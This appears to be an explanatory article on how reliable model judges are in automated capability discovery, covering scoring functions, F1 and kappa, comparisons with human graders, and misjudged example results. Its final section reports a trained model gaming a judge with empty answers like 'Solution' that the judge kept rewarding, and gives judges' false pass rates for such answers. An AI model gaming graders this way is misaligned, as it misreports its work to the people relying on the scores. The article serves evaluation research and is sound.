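# How reliable are model judges when models both propose and score the tasks in automated capability discovery?

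## What does automated capability discovery grade, and who does the grading?

Automated capability discovery is a way to find out what a large language model can and cannot do, without people writing the test questions. One model invents tasks, a second attempts them, and either code or a third model decides whether each attempt succeeded. The same model can fill two or all three of these roles. After several thousand rounds, the procedure produces a list of tasks and their outcomes, which developers can use to see where the tested model succeeds and fails.

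The usual alternative to automated discovery is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with answers supplied by people. Benchmarks take a lot of labour to write, strong models soon score near the top of them, and they cover only what their writers thought to ask. Automated discovery takes less labour and covers a wider range of tasks, but no person has settled the answers in advance. Nobody knows beforehand what the tasks will be, so the model that invents a task also has to invent a way of scoring it.

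Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) introduced the term "automated capability discovery" (ACD) and a working system in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*. Their *scientist* is the model that proposes the tasks and writes the scoring code, and their *subject* is the model being tested. A *judge* is a model that reads a task and an answer and marks the answer as a success or failure.

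### One cycle of ACD

ACD keeps a growing archive of discovered tasks and their outcomes, which starts with a few trivial entries. Each round, or "generation", begins with a prompt that shows the scientist the full code of one archived task that the subject succeeded at, plus short summaries of some others. The scientist then has to write a new task.

The proposing model writes a *task family*, a small Python program in a format simplified from a standard by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The program has three functions. One returns the data for exactly two related tasks, another turns that data into instructions for the subject model, and the last takes the subject's answer and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. If the scoring function crashes, the score is 0.

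The scientist then revises the draft tasks. The subject attempts them, and the scientist receives the result with a checklist for finding ambiguous instructions, instructions that give away the answer, and unintended ways to succeed. The scientist can also make the tasks harder or easier. It has up to five rounds, and the family is kept only if the scientist marks it as done, so the first check on the scoring code is done by the model that wrote it. The prompt for new tasks also includes a reminder that an earlier failure may mean either that the subject could not solve the task or that the scientist implemented it incorrectly. The archive records the same outcome in both cases.

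A novelty filter then accepts or rejects the family. An embedding model (a model that turns text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts land near each other) finds the family's five nearest neighbours in the archive, and GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, decides whether the family is "interestingly new" compared with them. The embedded text includes whether the subject succeeded, and the filter's prompt lists the subject's success among the factors to weigh. These verdicts on success therefore influence which tasks the archive keeps and which earlier task the scientist gets as its worked example in the next round.

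For the recorded outcome, the subject makes five attempts, reasoning in writing before each answer, and a success rate of 60 percent (three out of five) counts as success. Repetition reduces the effect of random variation in the subject's answers. It does much less about grading errors, because a scoring function that contains the wrong answer applies it to all five attempts.

In their main experiment, Lu and colleagues ran 5,000 generations with GPT-4o as both scientist and subject. In total, 1,330 task families, which they mostly call tasks, passed the novelty filter. The run cost about $450.

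### Two kinds of scoring function

The simplest example in the paper is a family called "Hello World". The subject has to repeat a greeting exactly, and the scoring function is one line:

`return 1.0 if submission.strip() == t['message'] else 0.0`

The scoring code removes any blank space around the answer and compares the rest with the stored greeting, character by character. This is an *executable check*, code that decides success without using a model. The result is unambiguous, but the check is strict enough to fail a subject that puts quotation marks around the greeting.

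The other example asks for a short story about, say, a child who finds a secret portal in the forest. The story should run to at least 200 words and have a clear beginning, middle and end. No string comparison can settle that, so the scoring function passes the instructions and the story to a judge built on GPT-4o, together with three criteria: the length, the structure, and whether the story follows the prompt. (A line of code could have counted the words. The example leaves the counting to the judge anyway.)

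The scientist chooses between code and the judge, and its instructions tell it to call the judge unless code would evaluate the task better. The subject matter also favours the judge. Lu and colleagues sorted the 1,330 families into 25 clusters, and while some of these cover programming, mathematics and puzzles, many more cover subjects such as storytelling, dialogue, poetry, humour, recipes and contract drafting. Most of the verdicts in the archive therefore probably come from the judge.

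### What the judge receives

The judge gets three things: the task's instructions, the subject's submission, and optionally a list of extra criteria from the scientist.

ACD prompts the subject to reason first and then give its final answer after the word "Answer:". It passes only the text after that word to the judge as the submission, which keeps a long chain of reasoning from influencing the score. But if a task asks for working and the subject puts it before "Answer:", the judge never receives it.

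The judge has no *answer key*, a reference answer to compare the submission against, unless the scientist supplies one. According to the prompt, a scientist who already has an answer in mind can put it in the criteria field, for example by requiring that the response include the name Alice. Without an answer key, a judge that receives a calculation has to either redo it or go by how plausible the result looks.

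The judge's instructions are to consider "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail", and not to let length influence the decision. The judge writes a brief rationale, then returns a single yes or no. Accuracy is one of six factors, and the prompt doesn't rank it against the others. These criteria are reasonable for a short story but strange for an equation, because a wrong answer with a fluent explanation can have plenty of depth and creativity, which a bare correct number lacks. It is hard to tell how much this wording affects the grades without running the same answers through a stricter prompt.

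### Who filled each role

Lu and colleagues ran three full experiments of 5,000 generations each. Besides GPT-4o, they used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Meta's Llama3-8B, a much smaller model.

| | GPT-4o on itself | GPT-4o on Llama3-8B | Claude Sonnet 3.5 on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 3.5 |
| Subject | GPT-4o | Llama3-8B | GPT-4o |
| Novelty filter | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
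| Judge | GPT-4o-based | GPT-4o-based | GPT-4o-based |
| Accepted task families | 1,330 | 1,395 | 2,873 |
| Cost | about $450 | slightly less | about 50% more |

GPT-4o was deliberately kept as the novelty filter so that different scientist models would face the same standard. Using GPT-4o as the judge in all three runs has a similar advantage, since differences between the runs cannot then come from a change of judge. But GPT-4o also had another role in every run. In the first it proposed and answered the tasks, in the second it proposed tasks for another model, and in the third it answered another model's tasks. If GPT-4o has blind spots or favors its own work, none of the three runs has an independent judge whose grades would reveal it.

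The third run also had the tasks that were hardest to judge. Claude Sonnet 3.5 proposed more abstract and interdisciplinary tasks than GPT-4o did, such as quantum-inspired biology or a language for an echolocating species in a dark, watery world. Lu and colleagues call such tasks extremely difficult to score definitively and suggest that they need more advanced forms of oversight, but the judge and its prompt stayed the same in this run.

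All three models date from 2024, which is worth keeping in mind before carrying any number from these runs over to a current judge.

### False passes and false fails

A verdict can be wrong in two ways. A *false pass* is a wrong answer scored as a success, and a *false fail* is a correct answer scored as a failure.

Lu and colleagues print two false fails. In one, the subject had to solve $2x^2 + 3x - 5 = 0$ and list all solutions. It answered "1, -2.5", which is right, and the judge failed it. In the other it had to find the volume of a frustum, a cone with the tip cut off, with height 10 and radii 5 and 3. It answered $\frac{490}{3}\pi$, which is also right:

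$$V = \frac{\pi h}{3}(R^2 + Rr + r^2) = \frac{10\pi}{3}(25 + 15 + 9) = \frac{490}{3}\pi$$

The judge failed that submission too. Lu and colleagues note that such errors can come from fragile parsing of the subject's reply. But the instructions in the frustum case asked for a detailed solution with all the steps, and the submission gave only the final value. A strict grader could fail it for that, so whether the verdict was false depends on whether the task was to compute a volume or to show the working.

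One of the paper's showcase successes looks like a false pass, although the paper does not label any example as one. The subject, GPT-4o, had to describe a solid object from three flat views. The side view is a rectangle with a triangle on top, 5 units tall in all, and the front view gives the triangle's height as 3. That suggests a pyramid standing on a block 2 units high. GPT-4o described a square pyramid, 3 units from base to apex, and then gave the total height as 5. A pyramid alone would have no rectangle in its side view, yet in the fuller version of its answer GPT-4o even calls the object "a perfect pyramid shape". The views are hard to reconcile, so the task is partly to blame. Still, ACD recorded a success, and Lu and colleagues picked it out by hand as an example of surprisingly good spatial reasoning.

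To compare judges, one needs rates:

$$\text{false pass rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers scored as successes}}{\text{all wrong answers}}$$

$$\text{false fail rate} = \frac{\text{correct answers scored as failures}}{\text{all correct answers}}$$

The denominators of a judge's error rates are easy to mix up. Suppose a subject gives 80 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, and the judge passes 76 of the correct ones and 5 of the wrong ones. The false fail rate is 4 out of 80, or 5 percent. The false pass rate is 5 out of 20, or 25 percent, even though only 5 of the 81 answers the judge passed are wrong. The judge is right 91 times in 100, but this overall accuracy doesn't show how often it passes wrong answers.

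Both rates can be calculated only if someone knows which answers are correct. That is easy for the quadratic equation, but for a short story or an invented language, "correct" can only mean something like "a careful person who read the instructions would accept it", and people may disagree about that. Lu and colleagues used a survey of human graders as their standard.

### How two later systems score their tasks

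Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025), in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, kept the terms scientist and subject and much of the format, but made an answer key standard for every task. Their system, Active learning for Capability Evaluation (ACE), divides a field into areas and narrower capabilities, then generates many problems for each capability. Their experiments covered 78 capabilities and 8,529 tasks in mathematics. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and solved each problem, then checked the solutions in a separate pass and discarded those it judged wrong. The remaining solutions serve as keys. To score a subject's answer, a judge compares it with the key, giving 1 if they match and 0 if not.

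This makes the judge's job much easier, since it only has to compare two answers instead of finding one. But the grade now depends on the answer key being correct. If o4-mini makes a mistake in solving a problem and misses it when checking, a subject with the right answer is marked wrong, however good the judge is at comparing. Afkanpour and colleagues list ACE's reliance on a scientist model to generate, verify and score the tasks as a limitation.

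AC/DC, introduced in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026), builds directly on ACD's prompts. Unlike ACD, it breeds a population of small models by merging the weights of existing ones, while a scientist keeps producing new tasks to select them by. It also makes one significant change to the scoring. ACD leaves the choice of method fairly open, but AC/DC requires the scoring function to compute the correct answer itself whenever a task involves mathematics or code. In one example, the function calculates the area of a circular segment from the radius and angle, then compares it with the submission to two decimal places. If the task is to write a program, a helper extracts the subject's code and the scoring function runs it.

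A judge still grades everything else, using a prompt almost identical to ACD's. Dai and colleagues use the same model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as both scientist and judge. Some task families use both code and a judge. In a task about logical fallacies, for example, code first checks that the answer contains the four required sections, and then the judge grades it using criteria that name the expected fallacy.

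AC/DC also deletes any task that no model in the population solved and restores the task's parent. The rule is meant to remove impossible tasks, and it should also catch scoring functions so broken that no model can pass them. But because it removes sound tasks that are simply too hard too, it suits a system for breeding models better than one for finding failures. AC/DC has no matching rule for a scoring function that passes every model. It treats such a task as easy and prompts the scientist for a harder version.

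## How often do the judge's verdicts match those of human graders?

For ACD, the evidence comes from one survey of paid online participants. The automated judge's verdicts matched theirs with an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 means perfect agreement. This is limited evidence of reliability, because F1 doesn't measure everything that matters about a judge and the participants spent only about a minute on each task.

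### The ACD survey

Lu and colleagues recruited people through CloudResearch, a platform for paid online studies, and looked for participants who had used language models such as ChatGPT. Participants first read a task's short description, the capability under test and the exact instructions. They then judged whether the instructions made sense and fitted the description, and rated the task's difficulty on a five-point scale from "Very Easy" (simple factual recall) to "Very Difficult" (highly specialised knowledge or complex reasoning). Next, they read the subject model's final answer and judged whether the model had completed the task and whether that result was surprising. They could answer "unsure" about the instructions and about the model's success.

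The human graders earned $0.25 per task and had up to two minutes for each. Their pay averaged $15.79 an hour, which implies that they spent about 57 seconds per task. That is enough time to read a 200-word story and decide whether it has a beginning, a middle and an end, but not much time to check a volume calculation or a contract clause. The survey form also had no answer key.

The survey cost $329.25 including service fees. At $0.25 per grading, that pays for at most 1,317 gradings, fewer than the 1,330 task families in the archive. So the survey cannot have had several people grade every family, although it may have done so for a smaller sample. The paper's account of the survey doesn't say how many people took part or how often two of them agreed about the same task. Without a figure for agreement between people, it is hard to tell whether 0.86 is near the best any grader could achieve.

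Participants found 92.2 percent of the tasks clear and valid. If that rate holds across the archive, around 100 of the 1,330 families have instructions that a reader would find confused or off target. Tasks could also pass this check fairly easily, because a task with contradictory measurements can look sensible at a glance and nobody asked the participants whether the tasks had solutions.

False passes outnumbered false fails in the judgments of success. Both misjudged answers that the paper prints are false fails, so its examples don't represent its errors very well. F1 was reasonably high for tasks that participants rated from "Very Easy" to "Difficult" but dropped for "Very Difficult" ones. The paper describes the result as agreement with "automated scoring", which suggests that the result combines the judge's verdicts with those of executable checks. If so, the judge's own F1 could be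 higher or lower than 0.86.

The survey covered only the run in which GPT-4o both proposed and answered the tasks. No human graded the other two runs, one with Llama3-8B as subject and one with Claude Sonnet 3.5 as scientist. An earlier workshop abstract about the same system, *Beyond Benchmarking*, gives an F1 of 0.9 for GPT-4o but doesn't explain how the survey worked, so the later figure is better to use.

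### What an F1 of 0.86 can hide

F1 treats the human verdicts as the truth and combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the judge's passes that people also passed. Recall is the share of the answers people passed that the judge passed too. F1 is their harmonic mean, which simplifies to:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{true passes}}{2 \times \text{true passes} + \text{false passes} + \text{false fails}}$$

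F1 doesn't count true fails, the wrong answers that the judge correctly rejected. A judge could therefore be very bad at rejecting wrong answers and still have a high F1, as long as most of the answers are right.

Cohen's kappa is a measure that does use all four outcomes. It compares the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement $p_e$ that would arise by chance if the judge and the humans each kept their overall pass rates but handed out their verdicts at random:

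$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

The following counts are invented. Both columns give an F1 of 0.86, but human graders accept 80 percent of the answers in the left column and 50 percent in the right.

| | Mostly correct answers | Half correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| True passes | 720 | 440 |
| False fails | 80 | 60 |
| False passes | 150 | 80 |
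| True fails | 50 | 420 |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Simple agreement | 77% | 86% |
| Wrong answers passed | 75% | 16% |
| Kappa | 0.17 | 0.72 |

In the left column, the judge passes 870 of 1,000 answers and people pass 800. Chance agreement is $0.87 \times 0.80 + 0.13 \times 0.20 = 0.722$, so kappa is $(0.77 - 0.722)/(1 - 0.722)$, or about 0.17. The judge passes three quarters of the wrong answers. A judge that passed every answer would have a higher F1, 0.89.

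Which column is closer to ACD depends on how many of the surveyed answers were correct, which can't be determined from F1 alone. Lu and colleagues chose F1 because researchers often prefer it to plain accuracy when one outcome is much more common than the other. That reasoning works when the rare outcome is treated as the positive class. If successes are the common outcome, F1 mostly measures the easier task of recognizing successes, while someone looking for the subject's failures cares most about how well the judge recognizes failures.

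One remedy is macro F1, which is the average of the F1 for passes and the F1 for fails. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, uses it so that the more common verdict doesn't dominate the score. In the invented example, macro F1 is 0.58 on the left and 0.86 on the right.

The lower F1 on "Very Difficult" tasks may have three causes. The judge may get worse as tasks get harder. F1 also falls when the subject gets fewer tasks right, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. For example, a judge that fails 10 percent of correct answers and passes 20 percent of wrong ones has an F1 of 0.92 if the subject gets 80 percent of the tasks right, but 0.82 if the subject gets only 40 percent right. Finally, the participants probably made more mistakes of their own on the hardest tasks. We can't separate these effects from the drop in F1 alone.

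### Agreement in other automated graders

Comparisons between model judges and people became common after 2023, when Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions. They reported that GPT-4, when choosing between two answers, agreed with people more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But GPT-4 is now an old model, and choosing the better of two answers differs from deciding whether one answer is correct. Newer studies are more useful for assessing automated capability discovery, although none tests tasks that a model invented in an open-ended search.

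Agreement is highest where the criteria leave little to interpret. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks for AI agents, uses criteria such as whether a computed value falls within a tolerance or a document contains a required field. Its automated grader agreed with human raters on 96.2 percent of verdicts, and the raters agreed with each other on 99.8 percent. The grader and a human therefore disagreed about 19 times as often as two humans did (3.8 percent against 0.2 percent), though *MKA* summarizes the result as 96.4 percent of the human level. In *JoyFrontBench* (2026), which tests agents on building web interfaces, the automated judge agreed with the settled verdicts of two evaluators on 83.5 percent of 726 pass-or-fail criteria.

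Agreement is lower when grading requires professional judgement. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of work from various occupations, experts compared pieces of work side by side, taking over an hour per comparison on average. An automated grader that OpenAI trained to make these comparisons agreed with the experts 66 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71 percent of the time.

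HealthBench, another OpenAI benchmark, scores answers in health conversations against lists of criteria. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), the benchmark's GPT-4.1 grader reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against physicians. The physicians' agreement with each other ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme.

OpenAI's *PaperBench* (2025) compared several model judges, including GPT-4o, the model behind ACD's judge, with human graders. The benchmark tests whether AI agents can replicate machine-learning papers. It breaks each replication into hundreds of small requirements, which the team wrote with one of each paper's authors. The team graded five partial replications by hand and compared the models' verdicts with those grades. GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.73 and the much smaller GPT-4o-mini had 0.59, against 0.49 for random verdicts. Two of OpenAI's reasoning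 models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did better: o1 reached 0.84 and o3-mini 0.83. o3-mini was also cheaper than GPT-4o, at $66 per paper instead of $120. The choice of judge model therefore matters, and ACD's was not particularly strong even for early 2025. However, PaperBench's judge has to find evidence in a large codebase, which is harder than reading a short ACD answer, so the 0.73 doesn't apply directly to ACD.

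For a short answer, the best match to ACD's survey comes from a Korean legal benchmark. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, had GPT-4o grade GPT-4o's own answers to questions about fire-safety regulations, so the judge and the subject were the same models as in ACD. The big difference is that this judge also had the official reply from the National Fire Agency. It agreed with human raters on 88.3 percent of answers:

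| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

These figures imply an F1 of about 0.91 and a kappa of about 0.74. The judge passed 3 percent of the wrong answers but failed 15 percent of the correct ones, the reverse of the bias in ACD. The official reply probably explains much of this. Chae and colleagues found that when the official reply was brief, the judge tended to mark down more detailed answers. The prompt was also stricter than ACD's, since it asked for answers that were both factually correct and sufficiently comprehensive.

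In one study, a model judge with an answer key was still much more lenient than human graders. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on public procurement disputes. The exam includes writing a legal judgment, which needs 50 out of 100 points to pass. The official committee gave the three models' judgments 37, 30 and 8 points. GPT-4o, which had the grading criteria and the correct legal analysis, gave them 88, 90 and 85.

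The two sets of grades were fairly close on language. Most of the gap came from the legal substance. The committee gave all three scripts 0 points for their use of legal provisions, while GPT-4o gave each of them 28 out of 30. Three scripts are far too few to estimate an error rate, but GPT-4o would have passed all three candidates, and it gave nearly the same score to the scripts that the committee scored at 8 and 37 points.

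A newer judge doesn't guarantee good agreement either. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested a university chatbot that explains the rules for postponing exams. Three people and GPT-5.4 scored its answers to 43 questions for correctness, on a scale from 0 to 2. GPT-5.4 matched the human consensus on 18 answers (kappa 0.14) from the deployed chatbot, which ran on a compressed small model. When the chatbot ran on the uncompressed model, GPT-5.4 matched the consensus on 30 answers (kappa 0.46). The judge, its prompt and the questions were the same in both tests, but the chatbot's answers were better in the second.

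That change was measured on 43 questions, and the two set-ups differed in several technical ways, so it isn't strong evidence of a general pattern. But it does suggest that a judge's agreement with human graders depends on which answers it grades. This is a problem for ACD because the survey covered GPT-4o's answers, and the same judge later graded Llama3-8B, a much weaker subject model.

The table shows the main comparisons. The measures differ from row to row, so figures are better compared within a row than down a column.

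| Study | Human graders | What the judge had | Judge and humans | Humans with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Paid online participants, about a minute per task | Task, answer, sometimes extra criteria | F1 0.86 | – |
| *MKA* | Raters from the field | Factual criteria | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| *GDPval* | Experts in the occupation | Pieces of work to compare | 66% | 71% |
| *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* | Physicians | List of criteria | Macro F1 0.709 | Macro F1 0.57 to 0.73 |
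| *PaperBench* | The benchmark's team | Paper and detailed criteria | F1 0.73 (GPT-4o), 0.83 (o3-mini) | – |
| Chae and colleagues | Two of the authors, with the official answer | Official answer | 88.3%, kappa about 0.74 | Kappa 0.88 |
| Karp and colleagues | Official exam committee | Criteria and correct analysis | 85 to 90 points against 8 to 37 | – |
| Farinas and colleagues | Three raters | Relevant policy passages | Kappa 0.14 and 0.46 | Kappa 0.60 (first set-up) |

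### When human agreement is weak evidence

All of these figures depend on the assumption that the human verdict is right. That is reasonable for a short story, but whether an equation is correct is a matter of fact, and human graders can get it wrong.

Human errors can make a judge look worse or better than it is. Suppose a perfect judge grades 1,000 answers, and people grade the same answers but make random mistakes on 10 percent of them. Measured agreement is then 90 percent, and the judge appears to have made 100 mistakes. Suppose instead that 200 of the answers are wrong, 100 of them convincingly so. If the judge and the people both pass those 100 and grade everything else correctly, agreement is 100 percent and the measured false pass rate is zero, even though the judge passed half of the wrong answers.

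Wrong answers can convince even expert graders. The Polish exam committee at first thought the models' judgments were legally valid, because they looked formally correct and used refined language. Its members noticed the invented provisions and faulty reasoning only on closer reading, as Karp and colleagues describe. The committee had time for a second look, whereas ACD's participants spent under a minute on average and had no particular expertise in the subject of each task. Their verdicts were probably closest to the committee's first impression, and ACD's judge is likely to share that kind of impression. If so, some of the "true passes" behind the 0.86 are shared mistakes, which raise the figure. Participants' careless slips lower it, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

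Graders don't always need expertise if they have reference material to check answers against. The two authors who graded the Korean fire-safety answers had no legal training, but they had the official replies and the relevant legal documents, and they agreed closely with each other (kappa of 0.88).

Readers can weigh such differences only if a study describes its graders. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, lists what a study should report: the graders' qualifications, their number, how the evaluators recruited them, how well they agreed, and any validation of an automated grader against humans, with the result. The standard is newer than the ACD paper and covers a different kind of test, but it is a useful checklist. For its survey, the ACD paper reports recruitment and validation, but not the number of graders or how well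 they agreed.

#### Criteria with more than one reading

Even experts disagree when a criterion is vague. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, had two physicians decide whether answers met each criterion. When they had identical text, they agreed on 75.6 percent of the criteria (kappa = 0.51).

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* argues that disagreement among physicians limits how well any grader can score. Physicians disagree in about 22.5 percent of cases, and in those cases any verdict contradicts at least one of them. On this view, the GPT-4.1 grader's score of 0.709 mostly reflects the ambiguity of the cases rather than the grader's weaknesses. The argument has some force, but ambiguity may not explain all of the grader's disagreement with physicians. In *JHealthBench-L*, automated graders scored between 0.667 and 0.674 against physicians on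 52 English cases, while physicians scored 0.728 against each other.

A judge can agree with a settled or averaged human verdict more often than individual graders agree with each other, because combining verdicts removes some individual errors. In *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), a study of question answering over long chat histories, an automated grader matched the settled human grades 88.3 percent of the time over the full set of cases, while the two human graders' first grades matched each other 85.8 percent of the time. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), a study of German tax law, individual graders disagreed substantially, but the automated scores followed the average human score quite closely, with a rank correlation of 0.72. A survey with one grader per task has no such average to compare against.

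Ambiguity lowers agreement more when the judge must answer yes or no. *RECITE* (2026) compared a GPT-4o judge with ten experts on revised eligibility criteria, the rules for who can join a clinical trial. For scores from 0 to 4, their agreement (kappa) was 0.69, within the range of agreement between the experts. For yes-or-no verdicts it was 0.29, with a large margin of uncertainty. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the kappa used for the five-point scale gives partial credit for near misses. Still, ACD's judge has to return a yes or no for stories, recipes and dialogues, where partial success is common.

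Rewriting vague criteria can make model judges agree more with each other without making them agree more with human graders. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found this when it tested clarified criteria with five judges on summaries, dialogue and health answers.

Measured agreement also depends on how a study asks for human opinions. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts reviewed a model's grading of business cases and rated 96 percent of it acceptable or mainly acceptable. The rank correlation between the model's scores and scores that people had assigned independently was only 0.54, although this was close to the agreement among the human graders. People will evidently approve many grades that they would not have given themselves. The ACD survey avoided this problem because its participants gave their own verdict on each answer without being shown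 the judge's.

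## How do grading errors turn into false reports of capability or failure?

One wrong verdict among ACD's 1,330 task families does little harm by itself. It becomes a false report when someone draws a conclusion from that entry, and people tend to pick out surprising entries. Lu and colleagues hand-picked surprising or illustrative examples to print, and several of these are not very convincing on a second reading.

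### Showcase results that look misjudged

The paper acknowledges two false fails. The quadratic equation is the clearer case, since both roots in the answer satisfy it ($2 + 3 - 5 = 0$ and $12.5 - 7.5 - 5 = 0$). In the frustum case, GPT-4o may have written the required steps before "Answer:", in text the judge wasn't given.

The objections that follow are not in the paper. They come from working through the tasks as printed.

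One headline failure has the title "Unable to Follow Simple Instructions in Sequence". GPT-4o had to take "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog." and apply three changes in order:

1. Reversing the words gives "dog. lazy the over jumps fox brown quick The".
2. Capitalising each word gives "Dog. Lazy The Over Jumps Fox Brown Quick The".
3. Replacing "dog" with "cat" changes nothing if the replacement is case-sensitive, because the text now contains "Dog" and no "dog".

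GPT-4o's answer was exactly the string in step 2. Most people would probably have wanted "Cat." at the front, so the verdict is defensible. But a short Python program that carried out the three steps literally would print the same string, so the task can't show whether a model forgot the last step or followed it exactly as written.

The spatial reasoning success has a more serious problem than GPT-4o's missing block, because no object fits both views in the task. The front view shows a square 4 units high with a triangle of 3 units on top, for a total height of 7, but the side view gives a total height of 5. The best answer would have pointed out this contradiction, and ACD recorded a success for an answer that didn't mention it.

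Another showcase success asked for a "mathematically sound" model of an ecosystem in a crystal cave. GPT-4o wrote the equation for the crystals as

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = r_1 x_1 - d_1 x_1$$

so the crystals either grow forever, die out, or stay constant in the special case $r_1 = d_1$. GPT-4o then listed an equilibrium in which crystals, algae, fish and predators all survive, and proposed to test its stability by checking that all eigenvalues of the Jacobian (the matrix of the system's partial derivatives) have negative real parts. At that equilibrium one eigenvalue is $r_1 - d_1$, which has to be zero. The proposed test can never succeed. A lenient grader might still accept the answer as a sketch, but it is hard to call it sound.

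A third kind of error may have nothing to do with the judge. In the run with Claude Sonnet 3.5 as scientist, GPT-4o had to build a cipher from ten colour words. The printed answer uses ten animals instead, but encodes the message correctly. Every task family holds two tasks, so this may well be a correct answer to a sibling task about animals. Two printed successes from the same run also have answers that don't match their tasks. A task about the constructed language Lojban has an answer about another constructed language, Ithkuil. A task about an echolocating species called the Resonants has an answer about "Chromavores" on a gaseous planet, which the instructions never mention. The paper's main text gives a shorter Resonants answer that does describe echoes, so at least that mix-up probably happened when the appendix was compiled. The cipher answer uses animals in both the main text and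 the appendix, so comparing them doesn't show whether it was mixed up in the same way.

Other printed failures were graded correctly. GPT-4o answered 10 for a sum that equals 12. Llama3-8B put a monthly loan payment at $382.00 when the formula gives about $377.42, and it gave 1931 for an RSA decryption key that should be 2753. The printed cases are hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate, but they show that people choosing examples with some care still missed questionable verdicts.

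### Why surprising results attract errors

Suppose a judge passes 90 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones. The rates are invented, and the judge grades 1,000 answers in each row:

| Answers that are right | Right, passed | Wrong, passed | Reported successes that are false | Right, failed | Wrong, failed | Reported failures that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 180 | 67% | 10 | 720 | 1% |
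| 50% | 450 | 100 | 18% | 50 | 400 | 11% |
| 90% | 810 | 20 | 2% | 90 | 80 | 53% |

The judge is equally good in every row. In the first row, two thirds of the reported successes are false because there are so many wrong answers for the judge to pass by mistake. In the last row, there are so many right answers that the ones the judge fails by mistake make up more than half of the reported failures.

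A pass from this judge multiplies the odds that the answer is right by $0.9/0.2 = 4.5$. If the subject had a one in ten chance of answering correctly, a pass moves the odds from 1:9 to 1:2, a probability of about 33 percent. If it had a one in a hundred chance, a pass raises the probability only to about 4 percent.

Surprising successes come on tasks the subject seemed likely to fail, in cases like the first row, and surprising failures come on tasks it seemed likely to pass, in cases like the last. For each cluster of tasks in ACD's automatic report, the scientist is prompted to list up to three surprising successes on challenging tasks and up to three unexpected failures on seemingly simple ones. The better the scientist is at picking results that contradict reasonable expectations, the more grading errors it will include.

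(In practice it may not be very good at this. Lu and colleagues found that the model sometimes flagged trivial successes as surprising. Their human participants called about 37 percent of tasks surprising, which was too many to be useful as a filter, and so the selection for the paper fell to the researchers.)

The table also assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same as tasks get harder, but ACD's survey suggests that they change. As tasks got harder, the success rate dropped steeply according to human graders but barely moved according to the judge. With the invented judge, if true success fell from 90 to 50 percent, the reported rate would fall from 83 to 55 percent. If the human verdicts are roughly right, ACD's judge passed a growing share of the wrong answers on harder tasks, where a success is most impressive.

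### What five attempts can fix

ACD gives the subject five attempts and records a success if at least three pass. Consider a task that the subject always gets wrong, with a judge that passes each wrong answer with probability 0.2. If the errors are independent, the chance of three or more false passes is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.2^k\, 0.8^{5-k} = 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003 \approx 0.058$$

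If the judge's errors are independent, a majority vote over five attempts lowers the false pass rate from 20 percent to 5.8 percent. But if the judge accepts the same wrong answer every time on one task in five, the rate stays at 20 percent however many attempts there are. And on a task where the judge passes wrong answers more than half the time, voting raises the false pass rate even when errors are independent, for example from 60 percent to 68 percent with five attempts.

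Many surprising successes can be false even when the judge's errors are independent across attempts. If the subject can always do one task in ten and never does the rest, about 34 percent of the reported successes are still false after five attempts with independent errors. If the judge repeats the same error on every attempt, the share stays at two thirds.

The real figure for a judge like the invented one probably lies somewhere between 5.8 and 20 percent, but nobody has measured it. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested automated graders that scored short factual answers from 0 to 1. Their three conventional model judges, which had reference answers, marked correct answers down by 0.16 to 0.20 on average. Two runs of the same judge on the same answer differed by only about 0.02. Most of the error therefore repeats from run to run,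 and as Feng and colleagues point out, averaging more runs doesn't remove that part. ACD's situation is somewhat better, because its five attempts produce five different answers and the judge may not misread them all in the same way. But if the subject makes the same plausible mistake in all five, the judge may miss it every time.

### Answers that pass without content

Judges can pass answers with no content as well as plausible but wrong ones. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) came across this problem, described in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, while training a model with rewards from a judge. The model's answers collapsed into phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", with nothing after them, and the judge kept rewarding them.

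They then tested ten such empty answers on a range of judges, using questions from five sets on mathematics and general reasoning. Four of the answers were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were openers like "Let's solve this problem step by step." They gave each judge the question and the correct reference answer, so it only had to detect that the response contained no answer.

| Judge | Average false pass rate | Worst case |
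|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
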